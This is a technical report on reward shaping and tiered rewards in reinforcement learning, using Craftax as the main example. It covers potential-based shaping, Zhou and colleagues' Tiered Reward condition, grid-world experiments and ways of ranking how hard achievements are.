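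Language models can also play the full game without any training on it. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested several of OpenAI's models, which chose one action at a time. Scores depended heavily on how the game was presented. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 0.3% of the maximum with Craftax's original text descriptions, 3.7% with pictures and 11.4% with a map made of text symbols. With the map and more time to reason, it averaged 15.8% over five episodes, or about 36 points, which is close to PPO's score after a billion steps of training.

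Creus Castanyer and colleagues also ran one episode with a stronger model, GPT-6-Astra, which earned 51.4% of the maximum, or about 116 points. The two lower tiers are worth only 79 points in total, so at least 37 of its points must have come from the Advanced and Very Advanced tiers. It therefore completed at least five of the achievements on which the agents of 2024 had made no progress. The model had help from a system that kept notes on its plans and gave it advice for each floor, and one episode is not enough to estimate its average score well. But the episode shows that an agent can get deep into the game without having trained on the tiered reward, which was used here only to keep score.

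## Whether tiers guide learning or change the task

During training, tier weights both score an agent's performance and determine what it learns to pursue. Whether that is a problem depends on what the designer wanted.

Researchers use the term reward shaping for two practices. In one, the game already has a reward that defines success, such as 1 for a diamond, and the designer adds hints to speed up learning. Good hints do not change which policy is best. In the other, there is no earlier reward, and the designer's rewards define the task. *medR* (2026), which designs rewards for medical treatment, notes that the usual guarantee for hints assumes that the original reward already defines the ideal behavior.

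In Craftax, the tiers both guide learning and change the task. Matthews and colleagues introduced them as a kind of hint to get agents into the dungeons, but agents are also ranked by the tiered total, so the weights help define success.

### Extra reward that cancels out

Rewards meant as hints can go wrong in simple ways. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

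Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward when the agent moves from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the score Φ is higher near the goal, riding toward the goal is rewarded and riding away is penalized. Ng and colleagues proved that this extra reward does not change the best policies in any game, whatever scores the designer picks. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some game, unless the designer knows more about how the game works.

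The reason is easiest to see over three steps, writing Φ₀ to Φ₃ for the potentials of the four states the agent passes through:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ = (γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Φ₁ and Φ₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. For an episode of T steps, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general result:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

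The agent doesn't choose its first state, so Φ(first state) is the same for every policy. If the game never ends and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(last state) shrinks to zero, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the order of all policies, including the bad ones.

A single step can still earn a positive reward, even when it is part of a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the guarantee only rules out an agent raising its total return by looping.

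### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Games like Craftax do end, and the agent's choices affect which state it ends in. The term γᵀΦ(last state) can therefore favor one policy over another. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent is one step away from two possible endings:

| | Original reward | Potential | Reward plus γΦ, with γ = 0.99 |
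|---|---|---|---|
| First ending | 0 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Second ending | 100 | 10 | 109.9 |

The second ending is better, but the shaped reward makes the agent choose the first. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

The solution is to set Φ to zero in whatever state the episode ends, including at a time limit. The final step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the extra reward on the final step, but that does not work because the states just before the end could have equally misleading potentials.

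This rule remains standard. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potentials from a model that interprets images and sets them to zero at the end of an episode. According to the paper, the guarantee holds even if the potentials change during training.

### Tier weights as a potential

A designer could use tier weights in this form by setting Φ to W, the total weight of the achievements unlocked so far in the episode. Unlocking an achievement of weight w then earns γ(W + w) − W, which is slightly less than w. Each later step without an unlock subtracts (1 − γ)W from the reward, and the last step of the episode subtracts W.

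Suppose an agent collects its first wood (weight 1) at step 10, enters the dungeon (weight 3) at step 60 and dies at step 100. With γ = 0.99, the extra rewards are:

| Steps | Extra reward per step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 10: collects wood | +0.99 | +0.895 |
| 11 to 59 | −0.01 | −0.348 |
| 60: enters the dungeon | +2.96 | +1.620 |
| 61 to 99 | −0.04 | −0.703 |
| 100: dies | −4.00 | −1.464 |
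| Whole episode | | 0 |

The total would also be zero if the agent had unlocked nothing or everything. But the agent keeps ordinary achievement rewards. In the same episode, 1 point for wood and 3 for the dungeon would add 2.55 to the return, so these rewards can change which policy is best.

A potential has to supplement an existing reward. If Craftax rewarded achievements only through this potential, every policy would receive a total of zero from them, and only the health terms would distinguish one policy from another.

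How well it supports that reward depends on the choice of Φ. Ng and colleagues suggest approximating the best achievable return from each state, since a perfect match would make the task easy to learn. If the original reward is only for defeating the necromancer, that return rises as the agent progresses, and so does W. But if the original reward is for the achievements, the return still to come falls as the agent earns them, while W keeps rising. The potential would then be a poor guide, although the best policy would stay the same.

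Ng and colleagues tried a potential of the first kind in a grid where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal. In Klassen's presentation, their simpler version is

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The potential rises with each flag. To use it, they had to include the flags collected so far in the state, much as Zhou and Garg did with achievements.

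An agent may also be unsure which stage of the task it has reached. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) handles this by averaging the potential over the possible stages, weighted by how likely each one is.

The same theory helps explain the lava deaths in Craftax-Classic. The game's health reward is 0.1 times the change in health, which is nearly a potential-based reward with Φ equal to 0.1 times health. But it lacks the factor γ, and it does not set Φ to zero when lava ends the episode. With both corrections, an agent with full health would lose exactly 0.9 in discounted health rewards whether it starved or stepped into lava, so it would no longer gain by choosing lava.

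### Two policies that swap places

Consider two invented policies that each complete one achievement every 15 steps. The thorough one stays in the overworld and completes 20 Basic achievements. The deep one completes eight Basic achievements, goes down the ladder, completes five Intermediate ones and dies. Leaving health aside, with γ = 0.99, their returns are:

| | Thorough policy | Deep policy | Better policy |
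|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | 5.84 | 5.28 | Thorough |
| Tiered reward | 5.84 | 7.23 | Deep |
| Flat reward, plus tier weights as a potential | 5.84 | 5.28 | Thorough |

Tiered rewards reverse the ranking of the policies, but using the same weights as a potential does not. Any Intermediate reward above about 1.6 would put the deep policy ahead.

Which order is right depends on the designer's aims. If the achievements are the objective, the weights reflect how many easy milestones the designer thinks a hard one is worth. A designer who would rather have an agent that reaches the dungeon should give a larger reward for reaching it. In that case, the weights are meant to change the best policy.

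A perfect player would complete every achievement with either flat or tiered rewards, so the choice between them matters most for imperfect policies like these two, which have to give up some achievements to get others.

### When only the last milestone matters

If a designer cares only about defeating the necromancer, the other 66 achievements are just hints, yet they are worth 218 of the 226 points. The tiered reward therefore ranks an agent that completes all 66 but never defeats the necromancer above one that earns 150 points from the hints and wins half its games, for an average of 154.

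In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) study when milestone rewards help an agent reach a final goal. They assume that the agent can pass each milestone only once per episode, all milestones earn the same reward, and an action always has the same result in a given state. Their proofs use value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state from the values of neighboring states, so each round of updates extends a reward's effect to states one step farther away.

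Tiered rewards clearly help when every route to the goal passes through the same milestones in the same order. They reduce the number of rounds needed to find a route from the distance between the start and the goal to the longest gap between consecutive milestones. In one small maze, this cuts the number from eight to three, and the agent still finds the shortest route. The game's layout keeps these rewards from changing the best policy, even though they are not potential-based.

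If several routes lead to the goal, the agent can still learn faster, but it may take a longer route to collect more milestones. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a maze where picking up a key or opening a door earned 2 points. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors.

| Reward for the goal | Average steps to the goal after training | Average points from keys and doors |
|---|---|---|
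| 10 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 4.5 |

With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal 12 steps sooner gains about 2 points if the goal is worth 10, but about 200 if it is worth 1,000. The extra keys and doors on the long route are worth about 8 points before discounting, so the agent took that route only when the goal's reward was small.

In Craftax, defeating the necromancer earns 8 points, the same as any other Very Advanced achievement. Players can also skip many achievements on the way down, such as eating a snail. The game therefore resembles the maze with several routes, although the proofs don't cover its unequal rewards or random events. Zhai and colleagues suggest that their method would extend to unequal rewards between fixed limits, but leave the proof for later work.

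They also tried different rewards in a small Pac-Man game, where the player wins by eating every food pellet. The reward was +10 for winning and -10 for losing.

| Extra rewards | Games won after 500 training episodes | Games won after 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 12.9% |

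Larger milestone rewards sped up early learning in this game without distracting the agent, because it needs every pellet to win. The reward for survival distracted the agent, which concentrated on dodging the ghost and neglected the food.

OpenAI also rewarded some milestones more than others when it trained agents for the team battle game Dota 2. Zhai and colleagues list the rewards as 2.25 to 4.5 points for destroying a tower, depending on the tower, 6 for destroying barracks, and 5 for winning. A team must destroy several towers before it can attack the enemy's base, so much of this reward came from events on the way to winning.

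*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that milestone rewards raised success in one small grid game and lowered it in another. In the first, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and PPO succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without extra rewards and in 100% with hand-designed ones. The second only required finding a goal somewhere in four connected rooms, and hand-designed rewards lowered success from 27.2% to 17.7%. Wang and colleagues note that even a one-time milestone reward can change which route an agent prefers.

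### Agents that never reach the best policy

A defender of ordinary tiers can reply that the theorem concerns the best policy, which agents in hard games never come close to. In the *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* experiments, for example, PPO still earned less than a fifth of Craftax's maximum after two billion steps. If tiers help such an agent reach the dungeon, it may matter little that they would slightly mislead a perfect player.

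Potential-based rewards preserve the ranking of all policies, including imperfect ones. But this guarantee does not determine which policies an agent will find during training, or how quickly.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with PPO in a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. They based the potential on the distance to the goal, measured either in a straight line or along the shortest safe path. Each version had ten training runs. With a seven-by-seven view, the results were:

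| Extra reward | Final success rate | Early training episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest safe path | 93% | 28.9% |
| Reward for getting closer, with no charge for moving away | 0% | 7.7% |

The first three versions have almost exactly the same best policy, but agents learned very differently with them. Any benefit from the straight-line potential was unclear because results varied widely between runs, but it more than doubled early deaths. The potential rose from −1 at the start toward zero at the goal. It also had to be zero when the agent died, so stepping into lava gave an immediate reward. Halfway to the goal, that reward was about 0.5, while a step in the right direction gave at most 0.12. The extra rewards canceled out over a whole episode, but an untrained agent had not yet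 learned this.

Tier weights used as a potential would have the reverse problem. An agent that has unlocked 15 Basic achievements and then enters the dungeon has a potential of 18, so it loses 18 points at once if it dies there. It would lose the 15 points for its earlier achievements whenever it died, but a beginner's value function may not yet predict this. Training could then teach the agent to stay out of the dungeon, which tiers are supposed to prevent. No experiment described here tests this in Craftax, but *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) found that in simpler games, agents generally learned more slowly when tiers were used as a potential than when they were given directly as rewards.

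*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to every potential except the one at the end of an episode, which stays zero, can speed up learning without changing the ranking of policies. The right constant depends on the game's rewards and the agent's initial value estimates. But the shift doesn't reliably prevent failures. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a grid with walls instead of lava and a smaller view for the agent. Three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, and two of ten still failed with a shifted potential. All ten runs without extra rewards succeeded.

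Evidence from a harder game also supports the reply. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely score without a novelty bonus. They tried three ways of keeping that bonus from changing the best policy. One takes back the whole bonus at the end of the episode, another takes back each part after a delay, and the third gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training. None of the three did better than the ordinary novelty bonus, RND, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

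Forbes and colleagues developed a method that adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action looks best under the game's own reward. This method improved on ordinary RND. An agent can therefore learn a hard game with bonuses that preserve the best policy, but taking back every bonus to preserve it can hinder learning.

Some designers give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) trains language models to complete tasks on websites and rewards progress toward subgoals without that guarantee. It argues that frequent feedback is crucial for long tasks. A designer who wants an agent to defeat the necromancer could use tiers in the same way, but would then have to judge the agent by how often it wins, because its total tiered reward could rise without a single victory.

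## Tiers over states, with a guarantee

A designer can guarantee something about the best policy without starting from an existing reward, by stating which policies count as better than others and then looking for rewards whose best policy always meets that standard. Zhou and colleagues do this for games with places to reach and places to avoid. Their scheme, Tiered Reward, groups states into tiers and gives the agent a reward on every step according to the tier of its current state. This report calls it "state-tier reward" to distinguish it from the one-time rewards in Craftax.

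Three of the four researchers, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, had earlier studied which rewards agents learn from fastest. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), they looked for rewards that make the best action stand out and let the agent choose well without looking far ahead. They recommended that rewards for subgoals increase gradually as the agent nears the goal, and warned that giving every state a nonzero reward helps only if the designer chooses the rewards carefully.

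### Which policies count as better

The simplest version has three tiers: obstacles (such as lava), goals, and a background that contains every other state. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the episode. Let Gₜ be the probability that the agent has reached a goal by step t, and Oₜ the probability that it has hit an obstacle by then. Policy A dominates policy B if, at every step t,

Gₜ(A) ≥ Gₜ(B) and Oₜ(A) ≤ Oₜ(B)

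and at least one of these probabilities differs at some step. Whatever the deadline, A is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a small textbook grid that has a goal and a lava cell, where the agent slips on 20% of its moves. Always going right is slightly more likely to reach the goal than always going left, but also more likely to end in lava, so neither policy dominates the other. A policy that heads for the goal from every cell dominates always going right.

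Pareto-optimal policies can behave very differently from one another. If every route to the goal carries some risk of lava, a policy that avoids both the goal and the lava is Pareto-optimal, because no policy can reach the goal without adding risk. Pareto optimality therefore does not rule out the kind of avoidance that Matthews and colleagues saw in Craftax.

### A condition on three rewards

It may seem enough to give lava the lowest reward, the background a higher one and the goal the highest. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 such rewards at random for the textbook grid. In 90.5% of cases, some other policy dominated the one that the reward made best. The percentage depends on the grid and on the range of the random numbers, but two examples with γ = 0.9 show how the ranking can fail:

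- Lava gives −1, the background −0.2 and the goal 1. If the goal is 20 steps away and lava is one step away, walking to the goal has a return of −1.64 and stepping into lava −1.10, so the agent chooses lava.
- Lava gives −1, the background 0.2 and the goal 1. Staying in the background forever has a return of 2, so the agent avoids the goal.

The first failure resembles the lava deaths in Craftax-Classic. Zhou and colleagues prevent both with one condition:

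r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from staying in the background forever, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). It is −2 in the first example, so lava would have to give less than −2. It is 2 in the second, so the goal would have to give more than 2.

The proof compares early and late arrivals. Write b for the middle term. An agent that reaches a goal at step t collects the background reward t times and then the goal reward, for a return of

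b + γᵗ(r_goal − b)

The bracket is positive and γᵗ shrinks as t grows, so arriving later always lowers the return. For an obstacle, the return is b − γᵗ(b − r_obstacle), so arriving later raises it. Averaging over everything that can happen in an episode gives the policy's expected return:

V = b + (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ [ (r_goal − b)Gₜ − (b − r_obstacle)Oₜ ]

If one policy dominates another, its Gₜ is never lower, its Oₜ is never higher, and at least one of them differs somewhere, so its V is higher. The best policy has the highest V, so no policy can dominate it.

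The proof doesn't depend on the game's layout or how often the agent slips, so the same three rewards work in any game of this type. But the designer still has to know the game well enough to sort its states into tiers.

The condition also does not determine which Pareto-optimal policy the agent will prefer. Suppose γ = 0.9, the background gives −0.1 and the goal gives 1. The only route reaches the goal at step 10 in 90% of attempts and ends in lava at step 5 in the other 10%.

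| Reward for lava | Return from taking the route | Return from staying put |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.43 | −1.00 |
| −20 | −1.49 | −1.00 |

Both rewards for lava satisfy the condition, but with the larger penalty the best policy never tries to reach the goal.

Stronger guarantees require more knowledge of the game. The penalty threshold from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, for example, depends on how long episodes can last and how much the agent's actions matter. In a four-state example, a penalty based on only one of these quantities did not always produce the safest policy, and leaving out the effect of the agent's actions was worse than leaving out episode length.

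*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) also compares disaster with staying safe forever. An unsafe state there gives −C on every step and has no exit, while an agent that stays safe can count on a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). If a fatal mistake leads to an unsafe state within H steps, the comparison guarantees safe choices when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if H is 10 and 1.73 if H is 100. A designer therefore has to know how long before a disaster the agent can still prevent it.

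### Four tiers or more

A game with subgoals can have more than three tiers. Zhou and colleagues number them from 1, the worst, to k, the goal, and require

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < rₖ/(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0

No reward is positive, and one step in any tier costs more than staying forever in the next tier up. To satisfy the condition, they set the goal's reward to 0 and work downward, dividing each reward by 1 − γ and subtracting a small constant δ. Four tiers then have these rewards:

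| Tier | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (goal) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −δ | −δ |
| 2 | −11δ | −101δ |
| 1 | −111δ | −10,101δ |

At γ = 0.9, for example, one step in tier 2 costs 11δ, while an endless stay in tier 3 costs 10δ.

To extend the guarantee, Zhou and colleagues treat every tier above the agent's current one as a goal and every tier below it as an obstacle. The three-tier result then favors policies that climb quickly and don't fall back. This argument is weaker than the three-tier proof because the agent keeps playing after it changes tier. If the fastest route to the next tier led to a state where the agent was likely to fall back, the best policy might take a slower route.

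A second theorem shows that no other policy can, at every point in the episode, have spent less total time in the worst tier than the best policy and at least as much in every other tier. The proof only requires the worst tier to have the lowest reward, so the result would hold with smaller gaps between the tiers' rewards.

Even with these gaps, higher tiers do not take absolute priority. In the four-tier example with γ = 0.9, suppose an agent can either stay in tier 3 forever or take a shortcut that reaches the goal either immediately or after one step in tier 1. The agent gains from the shortcut if the chance of landing in tier 1 is below 9%, since 0.09 × 111δ is about 10δ. Larger gaps lower this threshold but never bring it to zero.

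*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single-number reward can express strict priorities of this kind. It replaces the number with an ordered list, in which a later entry matters only when all earlier ones are tied. The paper proves that one fixed policy can be best from every starting state, as with ordinary rewards.

### Tests in small grids

Zhou and colleagues also compared how quickly agents learn with state tiers and with two alternatives. The first, an "action penalty", gave −1 on every step and +1 at the goal. The second added the tiers to that penalty as a shaping potential.

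Their main test was Flag Grid, Ng and colleagues' flag-collecting game, with four flags. Moves succeed 80% of the time and are random otherwise. The first five tiers correspond to holding zero to four flags, and the sixth is the goal. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. Over 30 runs with each reward, the agent learned fastest with state tiers. It learned orders of magnitude more slowly with the shaped version than with the action penalty.

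The second set of tests used PPO on three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid games, with images as input. The agent must cross an open room in EmptyGrid, find gaps in the walls in FourRooms, and pick up a key and unlock a door in DoorKey. Each task had three tiers, based on distance to the goal in EmptyGrid and FourRooms and on completed subgoals in DoorKey. Zhou and colleagues judged every agent by MiniGrid's own reward, which is higher for reaching the goal sooner and zero for failure.

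Agents learned fastest overall with state tiers on all three tasks, again over 30 runs each. In FourRooms, the shaped version was ahead early on, and results with all three rewards varied widely between runs. State tiers beat the action penalty partly because they give the agent information about distance or subgoals, and the penalty does not. The shaped version gives the same information, so its slower learning must have another cause.

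Zhou and colleagues also tested Q-learning with different numbers of tiers in four grids, running each setting 300 times. The grids were a 90-cell corridor, an open nine-by-nine room, a slippery lake with holes, and a room with walls and lava. They counted the steps until the agent first reached the goal. More tiers made learning faster. State tiers always beat the action penalty and did at least as well as the shaped version, often much better. RMAX, an algorithm that builds its own model of the game, gave similar results.

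### Why the same tiers worked badly as a potential

The shaped version learned slowly because it gave a positive reward for steps that stayed in the same tier. The extra reward for such a step is γΦ − Φ, or −(1 − γ)Φ, which is positive whenever the potential Φ is negative, as it is in every tier below the goal.

This effect was large in Flag Grid. Zhou and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, which give the six tiers values of −1,111.1, −111.1, −11.1, −1.1, −0.1 and 0. An agent without any flags therefore gets an extra 111.1 for a step that achieves nothing, or 110.1 after the action penalty.

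The agent started with an estimate of 0 for every action and always picked the action with the highest estimate. After its first uneventful step from a cell, the estimate for that action rose above 0 while the untried ones stayed at 0. The agent then repeated the action, even if it led into a wall, and discovered anything else only through random slips. When the tiers served directly as rewards, the same step gave −1,111.1, so the estimate fell below 0 and the agent tried a different action next time.

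*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* gives a general form of this requirement. A step between two states with equal potential should not raise the agent's estimate, which means

r + (γ − 1)Φ ≤ (1 − γ)Q_init

where r is the ordinary reward for a step and Q_init is the estimate that every action starts with. In Flag Grid the left side is 110.1 at the start, so the condition fails when Q_init is 0. It holds when Q_init is 100,000, because the right side is then 10,000. Zhou and colleagues ran this second case too. High initial estimates made the agents explore more at first, and the shaped version no longer had its handicap, but state tiers still led to faster learning.

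Even a perfect potential can fail with the wrong initial estimates. In the same paper on shaping, an agent in a 25-by-25 grid used the best achievable return from each cell as its potential. It learned quickly when its initial estimates were 0, but failed to learn within 100,000 steps when they were −1 or 1.

Shifting the potential, the remedy mentioned earlier, would create a new problem in Flag Grid. Adding 1,111.1 to every tier except the goal would remove the positive reward for uneventful steps, but the potential would then drop from 1,111 just before the goal to 0 at the goal. The extra reward for the final step would be −1,111, so an inexperienced agent might learn to avoid the goal.

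The sign of a reward can also matter without tiers. According to *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), subtracting a constant from the reward works like starting with high estimates, which helps exploration in agents that choose actions by estimated return. In its experiments, the novelty bonus RND made DQN worse when the bonus was positive but better when it was always negative. State tiers may be fast partly because they are negative, although the action penalty was negative too.

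### Too many tiers for one scale

PPO and similar algorithms often need rewards of moderate size, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled the tier rewards in MiniGrid to lie between −1 and 0. They tried three, five, seven and nine tiers. In EmptyGrid, more tiers made learning faster and more stable. In DoorKey, seven and nine tiers performed about equally and were significantly faster than three or five. In FourRooms, five tiers worked best, and each further increase slowed learning.

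Zhou and colleagues think the rescaling caused the decline. The gaps between tiers grow so quickly that, once rescaling sets the lowest tier to −1, the upper ones are almost zero. They report values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵ for the tiers above the third. A network that also has to predict losses near 1 can hardly learn differences that small, so the upper tiers become indistinguishable.

The size of the problem depends on the discount factor. The table shows the ratio of the lowest tier's reward to the smallest nonzero reward.

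| Tiers | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 101 |
| 5 | 15 | 1,111 | 1,010,101 |
| 7 | 63 | 111,111 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 9 | 255 | 11,111,111 | about 10¹⁴ |

The reported values fit nine tiers at γ = 0.99. However, Zhou and colleagues say in a footnote that they used a discount factor of 0.5 in these experiments to make the rewards smaller. At that setting, the smallest nonzero reward among nine tiers would be about −0.004 after rescaling. A network should be able to distinguish that from zero, so rescaling may not be the whole explanation.

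The walls in FourRooms may also have contributed. The tiers there are based on horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, which ignores walls. An agent sometimes has to move away from the goal to reach a gap in a wall, and with finer tiers it is more likely to enter a lower tier on the way.

### Why 1, 3, 5 and 8 have no such guarantee

State tiers and achievement tiers both give more for harder or later stages, but otherwise they have little in common.

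| | State tiers | Craftax's achievement tiers |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer sorts | States | Achievements |
| When the reward comes | Every step | First completion in an episode |
| Sign | Zero or negative, with four or more tiers | Positive |
| Uneventful step | Costs more in lower tiers | 0, apart from health |
| Returning to an easier area | Costs more per step again | No cost |
| Ratio between neighboring tiers | Above 10 at γ = 0.9, above 100 at γ = 0.99 | 3, 1.7 and 1.6 |

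The three-tier condition does apply to Craftax in one special case. Suppose an agent has a single achievement left and treats it as the goal, with death as the obstacle. If health stays constant until one of these happens, uneventful steps give 0, so the middle term of the condition is 0. Death by a monster reduces health, so its reward is negative, and any positive reward for the achievement then satisfies the condition. A reward of 1 works as well as a reward of 8, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer tiered rewards in this case.

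With several achievements left, the overworld is no longer uniform, because it has rewards of its own. To put progress first, as state tiers do, each achievement would have to be worth more than all the achievements in lower tiers combined. Craftax has 25 Basic achievements worth 1 each, so if we ignore health and discounting, the smallest whole-number rewards that would work are 26 for Intermediate, 494 for Advanced, and 7,904 for Very Advanced. The actual Intermediate reward is 3, which outweighs only two Basic achievements.

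Discounting would weaken even those weights. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 26 that is 400 steps away is worth 0.47, less than the reward for a piece of wood the agent can collect immediately. In the three-tier game, the background offers nothing to collect on the way to a distant goal, so no nearer reward competes with it.

A designer could instead base Craftax's state tiers on the number of achievements the agent has completed, as Flag Grid does with flags. With 67 achievements there would be 68 tiers, and at γ = 0.99 the lowest reward would be about 10¹³² times the smallest nonzero one. If the tiers were floors, there would be only ten: one for death, one for the overworld and one for each underground floor. Death would have to be the lowest tier, or the agent could gain by dying early. The rewards would still differ by a factor of about 10¹⁶, a wider range than the one Zhou and colleagues blame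 for the slow learning in FourRooms.

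## Ranking difficulty and choosing the weights

Zhou and colleagues' condition sets the gaps between tiers once a designer has sorted the states, but it doesn't provide a way to sort them. To give larger rewards for harder achievements, a designer has to decide which achievements are hard, and then how much larger their rewards should be.

### What makes an achievement hard

A designer can rank achievements by their depth in the world, by how many other achievements must come first, or by how often agents complete them. Craftax mostly uses depth in the world. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* uses the length of the prerequisite chain. The longest chain in Crafter has eight levels: wood, table, wood pickaxe, stone, stone pickaxe, iron, iron pickaxe and diamond. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026)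 grade tasks for language models in a text-based crafting game the same way. Easy tasks have two or three levels of crafting, medium ones four to six, and hard ones seven to nine.

These measures can disagree badly:

| Achievement | Where | Levels in the chain | PPO's success rate | Reward in Craftax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a ripe plant | Overworld | 3 | 20.3% | 1 |
| Collect a diamond | Overworld | 8 | 30.5% | 1 |
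| Enter the dungeon | First underground floor | 1 | 86.6% | 3 |

The rates for the plant and the diamond come from Naderi and colleagues' agent after ten billion steps of Craftax-Classic. The rate for the dungeon comes from *SCALAR*'s PPO agent after a billion steps of the full game, so the comparison is rough.

Matthews and colleagues describe eating a plant as perhaps the hardest achievement in the original Crafter. When they trained PPO with memory on Craftax-Classic, the agent ate a plant only very rarely, collected the diamond fairly often and reliably completed everything else. Craftax still puts eating a plant in its Basic tier. That placement fits the achievement's depth in the world, because plants grow in the overworld, and its short prerequisite chain, because the agent only has to collect a sapling, plant it and eat the result. Neither measure accounts for the roughly 600 steps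 the agent has to survive while the plant ripens, so the difficulty shows up only in the success rate.

A higher tier might not have helped much. At γ = 0.99, even 8 points would be worth only 0.02 at the moment of planting, and it would take about 416 points to make the plant worth 1. A low success rate also shows only that an achievement is hard, not why. If agents fail because they die too early, as *SCALAR* suggests, a larger reward increases their incentive to survive without giving them practice at surviving.

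Success rates also depend on whose success the designer measures, when, and in which worlds. By 100 billion steps, Naderi and colleagues' agent was eating plants more often than it collected diamonds, the reverse of the order in the table, although these rates come from few episodes. Matthews and colleagues trained one agent partly in edited worlds, and it collected diamonds in more than 30% of those worlds but 7% of ordinary ones.

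Success rates can't rank achievements that no agent completes. When Matthews and colleagues published Craftax, their agents had made no progress on any of the 24 achievements in the top two tiers. Judged by success rate, killing a troll would have looked as hard as defeating the necromancer.

Human players' success rates can be used for achievements that agents have yet to reach, but people and agents find different things hard. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an OpenAI agent that learned Minecraft from videos of people playing, then trained by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of play. The paper compares the agent with people who had the same goal.

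| Item | People | VPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 57% | over 80% |
| Diamond | 15% | almost 20% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 12% | 2.5% |

The agent did better than people on the first two items and much worse on the last. Four out of five people who found a diamond also made the diamond pickaxe, while the agent made one in about one in eight of the episodes in which it found a diamond. A ranking based on people would have put the diamond and the diamond pickaxe close together, although the agent failed most often at the step between them.

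This comparison also shows that a raw success rate can overstate the difficulty of a late milestone, because the agent often fails before reaching it. Dividing by the previous milestone's success rate better measures how hard the step itself is. For a new game, a designer has little choice but to start by ranking milestones by depth or prerequisites, and can then use success rates to find misranked milestones such as the plant.

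### Crafter's score as an alternative

Crafter avoids ranking achievements in advance. Agents train on a flat reward, and the score described earlier combines their success rates with a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the rates. Hafner points out that this accounts for difficulty without anyone having to know it beforehand.

Suppose an agent with a score of 10% improves on one achievement by four percentage points:

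| Improvement | Gain in average flat reward | Gain in the sum of logarithms | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare achievement, from 1% to 5% | 0.04 | ln 6 − ln 2 = 1.099 | 10.56% |
| Common achievement, from 90% to 94% | 0.04 | ln 95 − ln 91 = 0.043 | 10.02% |

The flat reward treats the two improvements as equal, but the rare achievement raises the score about 26 times as much.

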